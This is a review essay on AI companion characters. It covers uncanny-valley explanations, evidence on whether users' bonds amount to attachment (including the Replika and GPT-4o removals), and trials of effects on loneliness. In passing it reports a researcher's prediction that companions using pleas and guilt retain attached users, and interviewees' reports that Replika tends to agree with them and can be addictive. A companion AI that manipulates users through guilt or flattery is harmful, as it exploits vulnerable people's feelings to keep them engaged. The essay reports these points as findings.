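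Many researchers think a character unsettles people when some of its features look more human than others, such as a doll's eyes in a face with human skin. On this view, a doll or any other character that looks only partly human is fine as long as its features are all equally realistic.

Another explanation is violated expectations. A realistic face leads people to expect a person's timing, movement and tact, and they feel uneasy when the character falls short. People expect less of a cartoon, so it is less likely to disappoint them. In a live experiment by Yin and colleagues, described in the review of 29 studies, users expected a more humanlike character to understand their emotions better.

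Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed in 2012 that people are disturbed by a machine that seems to feel. Some of their participants only read about a supercomputer, so the unease did not depend on a face. Yin's experiment also supports this idea. Eighty people spent about four minutes with a character shown as a still picture of a male face. Those whose character said it felt hungry found it more uncanny than those whose character recognised the participant's hunger. This explanation suggests a problem for companion apps, whose characters often claim to miss their users.

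### A realistic face that moves stiffly

Suppose Mara's app gives her character a photorealistic face, but the forehead and eyebrows never move and the smile switches on and off, and Mara finds it creepy. The company could replace the face with a simple drawing or improve the movement. The three explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen.

| Explanation | Simpler face, same stiff movement | Same face, better movement | Simpler face with very human movement |
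|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched features | Less eerie, because face and movement now match | Less eerie, for the same reason | Eerie again, because the movement is now too human for the face |
| Violated expectations | Less eerie, because Mara expects less | Less eerie, because it does what she expects | Not eerie, because it exceeds her expectations |
| A machine that seems to feel | Somewhat less eerie if it now seems less conscious | Possibly eerier, if it now seems to have real feelings | Possibly eerie, for the same reason |

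The last column is the best test of whether mismatched features or violated expectations cause the unease. Prolonged use would be another test, because Mara should gradually learn to expect stiffness from her character, while its features would remain mismatched.

Researchers can test the two middle columns together by measuring how much eeriness stiffness adds to each kind of face. If E is the average eeriness rating:

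D = [E(realistic, stiff) − E(realistic, smooth)] − [E(simple, stiff) − E(simple, smooth)]

If people merely dislike stiff movement, it should do about as much harm to a realistic face as to a less realistic one, so D should be about zero. The mismatch and expectation explanations both predict that stiffness does more harm to the realistic face, which would make D positive.

Amadou and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design and found no significant interaction between face and movement. Average eeriness was 3.71 for the photorealistic face and 3.96 for the less detailed one, and it was 3.92 with a still upper face and 3.82 with full movement. Neither difference was significant. But the less detailed face was also a realistic young woman, so the experiment did not test a drawing, and 31 people per face is a small sample for detecting an interaction.

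Older research supports a positive D somewhat better. Amadou and colleagues describe work by Rachel McDonnell and colleagues in which people found cartoon faces and the most realistic faces more appealing than those in between, and disliked faces that did not blink or that moved on only one side. Two studies cited by Diel and colleagues are more directly relevant to D. In one, people became more sensitive to wrong facial proportions as a face looked more human, and in the other, exaggerated expressions seemed stranger on more realistic faces.

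For Mara's app, a simpler face is probably the safer repair. Both repairs follow from the mismatch and expectation explanations, but a drawing costs less to produce than convincing movement and does not risk making the character seem disturbingly alive. Filmmakers and researchers can record an actor's face, as Amadou and colleagues did, but a companion has to generate its expressions during the conversation.

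### The effect in pictures and videos

Diel and colleagues carried out the first meta-analysis of the uncanny valley, covering 72 studies. Most used pictures or videos of faces, robots or animated characters. Across 247 results, the effect was large, with a Hedges' g of 1.01 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.22. Its size depended partly on how researchers made or chose the figures they showed.

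| Method | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distorting a face | 1.46 | 0.69 to 2.24 |
| Comparing existing robots, characters and people | 1.20 | 1.02 to 1.38 |
| Rendering figures more or less realistically | 0.99 | 0.62 to 1.36 |
| Blending one image gradually into another | 0.94 | 0.64 to 1.24 |

The average is probably too high. Small studies reported much larger effects than big ones, and when Diel and colleagues removed the 66 least precise results, g fell to 0.68. They also left out 26 otherwise suitable studies that gave too little information, and most of the missing results were not significant.

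Even 0.68 overstates the effect that matters to a designer. The meta-analysis covers both sides of Mori's valley: the drop from a clearly artificial figure to an almost human one, and the climb from there to a real person. The climb was much larger (1.34) than the drop (0.64). People usually prefer a real human to an android, but a designer has to choose between a cartoon and an almost human character, so the drop is the relevant figure. It comes from the full set of results, so it may be inflated too.

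The methods also test somewhat different things. A face with its eyes in the wrong place is unpleasant at any level of realism, so we can learn little from distorted faces about whether realism itself is a problem. Pictures of existing robots and characters differ in lighting and expression as well as human likeness. In the three studies that standardised these pictures, the effect was 0.82 and no longer significant. Altered pictures of animals produced an even larger effect (1.94), so human likeness cannot be the whole explanation.

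The mismatch explanation received less support than its popularity would suggest, because swapping features between more and less realistic faces had no significant effect on average. The review of 29 live studies nevertheless describes the explanation as having strong empirical support, citing an earlier review. This claim and the null result could both be right if only some mismatches matter, for example those involving the eyes.

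The review by Tao and colleagues seems at first to confirm Mori's curve. They ranked medium realism as the eeriest, with a ranking score of 74.5%, followed by high realism (44.7%) and low realism (30.9%). Their method, a network meta-analysis, combines studies that compared different pairs of levels. If one study compares high with medium realism and another compares medium with low, adding the two results gives an indirect comparison of high with low:

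high − low = (high − medium) + (medium − low) = 0.11 + (−0.16) = −0.05

None of these differences, measured in standard deviations across five studies, was statistically significant. Their direction is also confusing. The ranking puts medium realism as the eeriest, but taken at face value, −0.16 means that medium-realism figures scored lower for eeriness than cartoons. Tao and colleagues also write that medium and high realism "tended to be better" than low, which conflicts with the ranking too. If they had reversed the eeriness scale, the numbers would fit the ranking, but the quoted statement would be wrong. The ranking is therefore very weak support for the uncanny valley.

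### The effect in live conversation

People who talk with a character have more to consider than its appearance. *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* excluded studies that only showed people pictures or videos. Its results table lists eight of the 29 studies as evidence for the uncanny valley and the other 21 as unclear. Many of the 21 measured only whether people liked the character, so they could not have shown the effect clearly.

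Some of the eight do not fit Mori's curve either. In one, 25 children reacted most negatively to a Muppet-like creature that did not resemble a human or any real animal. In another, a highly realistic likeness of a celebrity was less uncanny than a cartoon version. That result fits the violated-expectations explanation quite well, because people know what the celebrity looks like, but a penalty for realism would have produced the opposite result.

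The reviewers rated 17 of the studies as weak in quality, 12 as moderate and none as strong. The average conversation lasted 11 minutes, and no study followed users over time to see whether they got used to the character. However, one experiment found that people became more accepting of characters showing emotion after interacting with one. If this effect continues over weeks, first impressions of a companion's face could matter much less than the picture studies suggest.

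An eerie character may still do its job well. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) describes Dai and MacDorman's two studies of consultations with a virtual doctor. In the later study, the doctor appeared at five levels of realism, from a cartoon to a real person. The doctor's bedside manner predicted whether people intended to follow the advice, but eeriness did not. Diel and colleagues found that uncanniness had no significant effect on how much money people entrusted to a figure in an investment game. These results concern brief encounters, and people may tolerate eeriness more readily in a doctor than in a companion.

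### Bonds with stylised characters

Anime fans provide the clearest evidence that affection does not require realism. Some call a favourite character their "waifu" or "husbando", from "wife" and "husband". Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychology study sheds light on the phenomenon of waifus and husbandos* that Connor Leshner and colleagues surveyed 977 fans who said they had one. The fans were 26 on average, and about 78% were men.

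Fans who put more weight on a character's physical appearance reported more sexual attraction to it. Those who put more weight on its personality, or who thought the character was like them, reported a stronger emotional connection. Appearance, personality and similarity were all associated with feelings of genuine love. Men reported more sexual attraction and women more emotional connection.

Leshner and colleagues surveyed people only once, so loving a character may have made its personality seem better, rather than the personality inspiring the love. They also recruited only fans who already had such a bond, so the study can't show how common these bonds are. And the fans had watched their characters without being able to talk with them. For a companion like Ani, which has anime looks but answers its users, the study is most useful for separating the roles of appearance and personality.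 A company could make its character sexier without making users feel emotionally closer to it.

A stylised appearance may even make a product depend more on users' bond with the character. In *From Virtual Trainers to Companions?*, Feng, Meng and Cheah ran five studies that simulated online fitness coaching. When digital coaches looked less human, users' intention to continue depended more on their parasocial relationship with the coach, possibly because a realistic trainer also looks like a competent professional, which gives users other reasons to stay. The result does not mean that people bonded more easily with the less human coaches.

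Exposure alone does not seem to explain the fans' feelings. Leshner and colleagues found that a character's role in the story did not predict love, sexual attraction or emotional connection, although they had expected that leading characters, who get the most screen time, might inspire more love than minor ones.

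## Is the bond attachment in the psychological sense?

Loving a character does not necessarily make it an attachment figure. The psychologist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain infants' ties to their caregivers. He thought that danger, illness, pain or tiredness activates an inborn system that makes a child seek a protector. Later researchers extended the theory to adults. Attached people stay close to the other person, suffer when the two are apart, turn to that person as a "safe haven" in distress, and rely on them as a "secure base", a source of confidence to explore and act independently.

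De Freitas argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) that users of AI companions show all four signs of attachment. He calls the companions "hyper attachment" targets because they combine qualities that rarely occur together. He says pets are available and do not judge but lack empathy, while people can empathise but are not always available. Much of his evidence concerns Replika, but he does not separate users who look at its animated figure from those who only text.

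### Closeness and comfort

In interviews by Xie and Pentina, 14 Replika users described talking with the app every day, for minutes to hours. Some kept it open while they worked, and others talked with it at lunch or before bed. In a later survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except close family. ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships.

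The habits are weak evidence of attachment, since people also read the news at lunch and before bed. The closeness ratings are stronger evidence, though regular Replika users may not have very close friendships.

Dogruel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Human Bonds*, interviewed 12 Replika users and found that their relationships deepened in stages as they confided more, much as human relationships do. The users drew emotional support from the app without expecting a mutual exchange. A one-sided bond can still be attachment, because infants are attached to their parents without looking after them. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines attachment to AI as a non-reciprocal emotional bond that people form through direct interaction. But this definition could also cover simple fondness, so a bond can meet it without having the four functions of attachment.

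Two other interview studies address comfort. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 active users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to the companions during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. *Human 2.0?* describes a study with 21 Replika users, who valued the app's constant availability but also said that it lacked sentience, tended to agree with them and could be addictive.

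The four studies interviewed only 65 people in total, all of whom used companions, so people who tried one and felt nothing are probably missing. A hot bath can be comforting too, so comfort alone does not make something a safe haven. If Mara, the imaginary companion-app user, gets bad news and wants to talk to her own character, and a different one would not satisfy her, that is much closer to what Bowlby meant. The interviews suggest that users seek comfort from their companions, but they do not test whether another chatbot would have comforted them just as well.

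### Confidence to explore

De Freitas considers the evidence for a secure base the most tentative of the four. In a six-week study, students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students without it. Of 1,060 American teenagers surveyed, 18% had used AI companions to practise social interactions. In a study that followed users over time, those who saw their companion as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with people.

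In attachment theory, a secure base would mean that Mara goes to a party full of strangers partly because she knows her character will be there when she gets home. None of this evidence is very close to that. The students without the app received nothing in its place, so almost any friendly programme might have produced the same benefit. A teenager who rehearses a conversation with a chatbot may be using it as a practice tool, like a mirror.

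### When Replika and ChatGPT changed

Software updates have let researchers study separation without having to take anyone's companion away. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adult subscribers outside Italy lost it too, and some took this as a romantic rejection. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, which many had found warmer.

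De Freitas and his colleagues studied both changes using 54,861 online posts and seven surveys with a total of 1,452 participants, according to *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (Lakhan, 2026). The posts came from Reddit forums about the two products. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the researchers compared the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after it. They classified each post by tone and main emotion, and recorded whether it expressed loss or mentioned mental health.

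| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| What users interacted with | Text and voice chat with an animated figure | A chatbot without a character |
| Warning before the update | None | OpenAI announced it in advance |
| Negative posts, 30 days before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts, 30 days after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

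Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common in both forums. Users described their chatbot as "gone" or "someone else".

Negative posts rose by 25 percentage points for Replika and 13 for ChatGPT. Replika's animated figure could explain the larger rise, but so could people's use of Replika mainly for intimate relationships, the update's removal of sexual content, or the lack of warning. The ChatGPT posts show that people can describe losing a friend or partner that never had a face or body.

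The share of negative posts is also different from the share of unhappy users. Suppose 13% of Replika users were already unhappy, everyone posted equally often before the update, and afterwards the unhappy users posted 4.1 times as often while the rest carried on as before. The negative share would then be:

(13 × 4.1) / (13 × 4.1 + 87) ≈ 38%

That matches the observed figure without anyone new becoming unhappy. For ChatGPT, the unhappy users would only have had to post about twice as often. Given what people wrote, some users probably did become unhappier, but the percentages cannot show how many. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users are more likely to be heavy users and that words such as "depressed" in a post are not a clinical assessment.

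### Grief, disappointment or withdrawal

People complain when a product they like gets worse, so the researchers also tried to separate grief from disappointment. They asked Replika users how disappointed they would be, and how much they would mourn, if they lost their companion, a pet, or other things they were fond of, such as apps, brands, cars, voice assistants and game characters. Users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion than by losing the rest, but they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and would mourn only a pet more.

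This is probably the best evidence that users' distress involves more than annoyance at a worse product. However, these users were only imagining a loss. The Reddit posts came from people who had experienced one, but who were not a representative sample. The term "hyper attachment" also seems rather strong, because users expected to mourn their companion less than a pet and felt less close to it than to their family. The companion stands out mainly in comparison with other technologies.

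Other researchers interpret the same kind of distress differently. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes a separate study of Replika's removal of erotic role-play and compares users' grief and anger to withdrawal from an addiction, though not a clinically diagnosable one. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which people who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that distress after the sudden loss of a digital support service may be an expected response and partly a matter of consumer protection.

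These interpretations imply different remedies. Someone who misses a useful tool should be satisfied with another that works equally well, and someone who misses the habit might settle for any sufficiently engaging chatbot. But Lakhan points out that an equally capable replacement may not relieve the sense of loss if the person misses a familiar partner.

ChatGPT users' behaviour after the GPT-5 update somewhat supports the idea of a familiar partner. OpenAI offered them what it called its most advanced model, and thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. According to The Decoder, about 27% of the posts showed attachment to GPT-4o, and the forced switch was a key reason for the protest. Even in this campaign, most posts did not show attachment. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as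 an option but later scheduled its final removal from ChatGPT for February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some users were trying to recreate it on their own computers, using OpenAI's developer interface.

*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) examined how people create, maintain and recover companions on ChatGPT, using 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 posts and comments from the Reddit forum MyBoyfriendisAI. Users' efforts to recover a particular companion suggest that they would not accept a substitute, but this evidence is not conclusive, because people also go to some trouble to keep old software when they dislike the new version.

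Companies could make these losses easier to bear. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that users reported grief comparable to that of losing a person, yet no platform had deliberately designed a way for the relationship to end.

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of people whose companions had changed or disappeared. Users often described separation distress, depressive symptoms and grief, and the review cautiously concludes that the experience resembles a breakup or a bereavement that other people do not recognise. But it covers only open-access studies of dependence or grief, so it cannot show how many users were little affected.

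A user may also be reluctant to leave because they want to comfort the character, which has little to do with needing protection. De Freitas argues that AI companions engage people's caregiving system, which motivates them to comfort someone who seems vulnerable. A user who keeps chatting because the character sounds hurt is acting more like a parent than a child. De Freitas predicts that pleas and guilt will be more effective at keeping users in the conversation once they are attached, but his short experiments with the chatbot Jessie could not test this.

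### A stricter standard

In *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, Khan and Blagrove (2026) argue that researchers use the word "attachment" far too freely. They write mainly about robots but also discuss companion apps. They rely on the psychologist Mary Ainsworth's distinction between attachment and other affectional bonds. An affectional bond lasts, concerns one particular figure, matters emotionally, makes the person want to stay in contact, and causes distress at involuntary separation. The bond is an attachment only if the person also seeks security from the figure and uses that figure as a base for exploring.

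By this standard, even a perfect study of grief could not establish attachment, because people also grieve for friends who never made them feel safe. Khan and Blagrove accept that users' grief over companion apps is evidence of parts of an affectional bond. Providing a secure base is one of the functions that would make such a bond an attachment, and De Freitas's evidence is weakest on this function.

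They propose that a study should answer three questions before it claims attachment:

- Does the bond persist after the novelty wears off, and does it show the other observable signs of an affectional bond?
- Does the person prefer this agent to an equally capable alternative?
- Does the person seek out this agent when distressed, and does its availability affect how they explore?

A fourth question, whether the agent calms the person's body under stress, concerns a different kind of tie, which they call an affective social bond. They also want researchers to distinguish "not met" from "not tested". Most of the evidence on Replika and ChatGPT leaves the third question "not tested", because users say they seek comfort, but the studies did not observe what they do under stress or compare their companion with another.

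Lakhan is cautious too, calling comfort-seeking and separation distress only "possible attachment-related functions" and the evidence for a secure base tentative. Lakhan also argues that neither a bond with an AI nor distress when it changes is enough to establish a mental disorder. Thin evidence does not rule out attachment, though, because weak studies can miss something that exists.

Psychologists often study attachment between adults with questionnaires and no physiological tests. When two people are married, researchers already have good reason to think that each might turn to the other for security. Whether people have that kind of relationship with a chatbot is in dispute, so Khan and Blagrove's stricter standard is not necessarily unfair.

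In a review of human–robot attachment, Mitchell and Jeon raised another objection. They worried that a strict definition would exclude the weaker ties that make up most of the field. Khan and Blagrove reply that weaker ties deserve names of their own. They do not rule out attachment to software in principle. They cite researchers who argue that believers' relationships with God meet the criteria for attachment, so an attachment figure apparently doesn't have to be physically present.

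### What attachment questionnaires measure

Yang and Oshio (2025), in *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, developed a questionnaire in two pilot studies and tested it in a third study. The questionnaire covers how people relate to generative AI such as ChatGPT, not to characters with a face or body. It measures attachment anxiety and avoidance, two dimensions that psychologists also use for human relationships. People high in attachment anxiety want emotional reassurance from AI and fear that its responses will be inadequate, while those high in avoidance are uncomfortable with closeness to AI and prefer to keep their distance.

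Anxiety and avoidance describe how people approach closeness, and a score on either does not show that a bond exists. If Mara worries all afternoon that her character's next reply will be cold, she would probably score high on anxiety. A colleague who finds the idea of confiding in software distasteful would score high on avoidance, despite having no bond with any AI. Low scores on both are ambiguous too. In human relationships they indicate secure attachment, but with AI they might also come from someone who uses it for spreadsheets and has no strong feelings about it.

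Neuroscience News' *How Humans Emotionally Bond With AI* reports that nearly 75% of the participants turned to AI for advice and about 39% saw it as a constant, dependable presence. A person could also rely on an encyclopedia in these ways without being attached to it. The article, which comes from the researchers' university, states that the findings do not mean people are forming genuine emotional attachments to AI.

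Another questionnaire, the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, comes closer to measuring a bond. Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed it in five studies with 1,259 people, and Lakhan describes its three parts: emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and moral consideration for AI. Moral consideration could raise a person's total score even if they felt no need for the AI. Khan and Blagrove note that a second questionnaire has the same name but a different structure, so "AI attachment" scores from two studies could measure different things.

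Even a perfectly worded questionnaire records only what people believe about themselves, which may not match how they behave. Someone may sincerely agree that their digital companion makes them feel safe and still phone their sister in an emergency.

### How many users feel a bond

Far more people have tried AI companionship than say they feel a bond. In a survey in the United States and Britain by the researcher Walter Pasquarelli, nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond or attachment to an AI system, the highest share of any age group. The question did not require all four functions, so the share who are attached in the strict sense is probably smaller.

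However, people may not recognise or admit how they use these systems. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which 92.9% of participants showed companionship-style behaviour in their conversation logs, but only 11.8% said that they used AI for companionship. It presents this as a finding about students, but the figures appear to come from *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,131 American adults using Character.AI, a mainly text-based service, and collected chats from 237 of them. Almost everyone on a service built around fictional characters will chat in a friendly way at some point, so the logs are better evidence of companionable talk than of hidden attachment.

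### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could recruit several hundred people who have used an on-screen companion for at least a few months, along with newer users for comparison. They would use logs to measure how often users sought out the character, and would test the other functions of attachment in the rest of the study.

To test for a safe haven, the researchers could give users a stressful task, such as a speech in front of judges, and randomly assign them to prepare alone, with their own character or with an equally capable one they have never met. Suppose heart rate rises by 20 beats a minute for those alone, 14 for those with the unfamiliar character and 13 for those with their own. The unfamiliar character would then reduce the rise by six beats and the user's own by seven, so only one beat of the reduction would depend on the character being the user's own. Rises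 of 20, 19 and 13 would support the attachment hypothesis better. The researchers should also let some users choose whom to contact, since people seek out a safe haven and don't just benefit from it when it is present.

Khan and Blagrove suggest separating an agent from its history with the user, which is far easier with software than with people or animals. For an on-screen companion, this could mean offering Mara four versions:

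| | Remembers Mara | Has no memory of Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Her own character's face, voice and manner | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| A different face, voice and manner | Version 3 | Version 4 |

If Mara prefers version 1 to version 2, the shared history matters to her. If she prefers version 1 to version 3, the familiar character matters to her even when another character has all the information about her. Khan and Blagrove would also ask whether she prefers the original to an identical agent with the same history. That question makes sense for a robot with a body, but Mara couldn't tell two perfect copies of a program apart, so she could choose between them only if someone told her which was the original.

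The secure base is the hardest to test. Researchers could invite users to do something unfamiliar and slightly daunting, such as joining a group of strangers, and randomly vary whether their character will be available before and afterwards. If the character serves as a secure base, more users should accept when it is available. An unfamiliar but equally helpful character should raise acceptance less. If it raises acceptance just as much, the benefit would come from having any assistant.

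To test how users respond to separation, researchers would need to pause the character for a few days while users kept an equally useful assistant with access to the same information. Another group could lose a different digital service they relied on. Comparing the two groups would help distinguish missing a companion from irritation at a fault. Deliberately pausing a companion could harm people who depend on it, so researchers might have to wait for a planned outage or limit the pause to hours.

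Showing the animated figure to only a random half of users throughout would also test whether a visible body strengthens any of the four functions, which the comparison of Replika with ChatGPT cannot do. If users sought out their own character under stress, took more risks when it was available and missed it when an equally useful assistant replaced it, that would be strong evidence of attachment. If they missed it but felt no safer or bolder with it than with a stranger, their bond would be better described as affection.

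## Does the bond help or harm over weeks and months?

A bond with an AI companion can improve or damage someone's life whether or not it counts as attachment. People usually feel less lonely just after talking with a caring chatbot, but trials lasting two weeks or more have so far found little lasting benefit, and the largest of them found harm. Nearly all of this evidence comes from chatbots without a face or body.

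### Relief after a short session

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) measured how people felt before and after 15 minutes of text chat. One experiment randomly assigned adults to chat with the researchers' AI companion Jessie, chat with another participant, watch YouTube or do nothing. Another group chatted with Jessie after being told it was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness from 0 to 100.

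| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with Jessie, described as an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with Jessie, described as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about 7 points whether people talked to Jessie, the AI, or to a person. Watching YouTube did not reduce loneliness significantly, and people who did nothing became lonelier. The groups were so small that the study could have missed a real difference between Jessie and a human partner. That partner was also a stranger whom the website had found within a minute, so the result does not mean that Jessie was as good as a friend. The group who thought Jessie was human is hard to compare with the others, because it includes only the 37% who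 believed the story.

Another experiment, with 1,381 people, tested why the companion reduced loneliness. It compared three chatbots that ran on GPT-4 with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with a caring companion and by 2.1 points after a chat with a formal assistant. It did not change significantly after a chat with a bot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. People felt far more "heard" by the companion (70.6 out of 100) than by the assistant (24.9), and this difference accounted for most of the companion's advantage. Caring words were enough to produce the effect without a voice or a face.

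In the longest of these experiments, 314 people chatted for 15 minutes a day for a week with Jessie, which could now remember earlier conversations. Loneliness fell after every day's session, from an average of 36.6 before the sessions to 30.7 after them. But the relief does not seem to have built up. Loneliness also declined over the week, at least as fast, among 362 people who only filled in a daily questionnaire. De Freitas and colleagues call the reductions "momentary". Momentary relief is still worth something, but it is not evidence that a companion makes people less lonely in general.

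### A stranger or a chatbot for two weeks

A trial at the University of British Columbia tested for a longer-lasting benefit. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). One group texted another first-year student they did not know. Another texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

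Students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam, a chatbot, than after journaling. By day 15, however, only those who had texted another student were less lonely than at the start, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and a chatbot gives them no chance to do so. A simpler explanation is that the students paired with each other gained an acquaintance on campus whom they might see again. These pairs met in person at the start of the study, according to Metko in the newsletter BrainPost, and the trial cannot separate the effect of gaining an acquaintance from the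 effect of texting.

This is consistent with the experiment in which Jessie matched a stranger, because a chatbot may be as pleasant as a stranger for 15 minutes but, unlike the stranger, can't become a friend.

### Three weeks with Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to text with Replika, a commercial companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof and did the task about 6.6 days a week. The 155 who finished completed surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21.

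The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a measure that includes satisfaction with friends, family and community), or how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. The Replika users had a stronger desire for company, support or someone to talk to on day 7 (1.95 versus 1.46 on a five-point scale) and day 14, but not on day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people, which would be encouraging. But the questions did not specify human company, and wanting support "right now" could also mean that Replika had not met a need.

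They also argue that the overall result hides an effect that depends on anthropomorphism. Among the Replika users, those who had wanted company more on day 1 saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger impact on their social lives. A mediation analysis estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. Here the link from wanting company to anthropomorphism was 0.54, and the link from anthropomorphism to reported impact was 0.30:

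0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16

The total link between wanting company and reported impact was 0.29, and anthropomorphism accounted for a little over half of it. There was no such pattern for the word games.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike mostly thought it had helped their relationships, but their scores on the longer social health questionnaire were no better than other users'. Someone who warms to a chatbot may credit it for a good week with friends that would have happened anyway. The researchers did not randomly vary how human Replika seemed, so the mediation analysis cannot show that anthropomorphism caused the reported impact.

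The three-factor theory of anthropomorphism predicts that people who need company will see machines as more human. In this trial, wanting company on day 1 did predict anthropomorphism (a correlation of 0.40), but loneliness did not (0.03). Some lonely people have stopped looking for company, so a loneliness questionnaire may not measure how much people want it.

Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had continued chatting with it, while 62% of the word-game players had continued playing. Replika was apparently less habit-forming than word games for these participants, who had not sought out a companion.

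### Growing attachment in a five-week study

A five-week study from Microsoft did find a growing bond. According to Guingrich and Graziano, Chandra and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 people to two groups. The researchers encouraged 89 of them to talk with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day about social and emotional matters, such as struggles in close relationships. The other 60 used AI and the internet as usual.

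The daily users became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. They also reported a growing preference for spending time with other people, contrary to what critics of companion apps would expect. Attachment was measured by questionnaire, so the higher scores do not show that anyone used the chatbot as a secure base.

Croes and Antheunis (2021) had earlier found the reverse. They had 118 people chat with the text chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks, for five minutes each time. Over time, participants liked Mitsuku less and told it less about themselves, and they did not come to see it as a friend. The results may differ because language models are much better at conversation than Mitsuku was, but Chandra's participants also talked for longer and about more personal things.

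### Text and voice for four weeks

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI tested whether the way people talk with a chatbot changes its psychosocial effects. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person to talk about anything they liked, personal topics such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal topics such as how history shaped technology.

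On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether these changes were caused by ChatGPT or by something else, such as holidays or the season.

After adjusting for daily use, Fang and colleagues found that people who used either voice ended up less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. The differences were very small (0.03 to 0.04 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.07 to 0.11 for dependence on a scale from 1 to 5), and they faded with heavier use. Among people who spent a long time with the chatbot, those who used the neutral voice socialised less and showed more signs of compulsive use than those who used text.

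Adjusting for time spent talking is a problem because the voices affected how long people talked. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. Comparing people who talked equally long partly undoes the random assignment, as does adjusting for conversation content in experiments on faces. Another version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effects. The safest conclusion is that using voice instead of text made little or no difference to loneliness.

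The link with heavy use was more consistent. Regardless of their assigned condition, people who talked with ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it, even after adjustment for their initial scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so usage time was not randomly assigned.

### Four weeks of personal conversations in France

The best evidence of harm comes from a trial that did include a comparison group. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the total at 12,365 people.

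The group that had daily conversations ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. They ate more dinners alone and, according to Osmonbekov, spent less time in person with friends and family. They still rated the conversations as pleasant, so people can evidently enjoy daily conversations that do them no good overall.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the smaller trials. With n people in each group, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

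δ ≈ 2.8 × √(2 / n)

Here δ is the smallest effect a trial can reliably detect, in standard deviations. It is 0.45 for the Replika trial, which had about 78 people in each group, and 0.06 for the French trial, which planned for about 4,000. The Replika trial would usually miss a small harm that the French trial could detect easily. The harm in France could also be statistically clear but too small for most people to notice.

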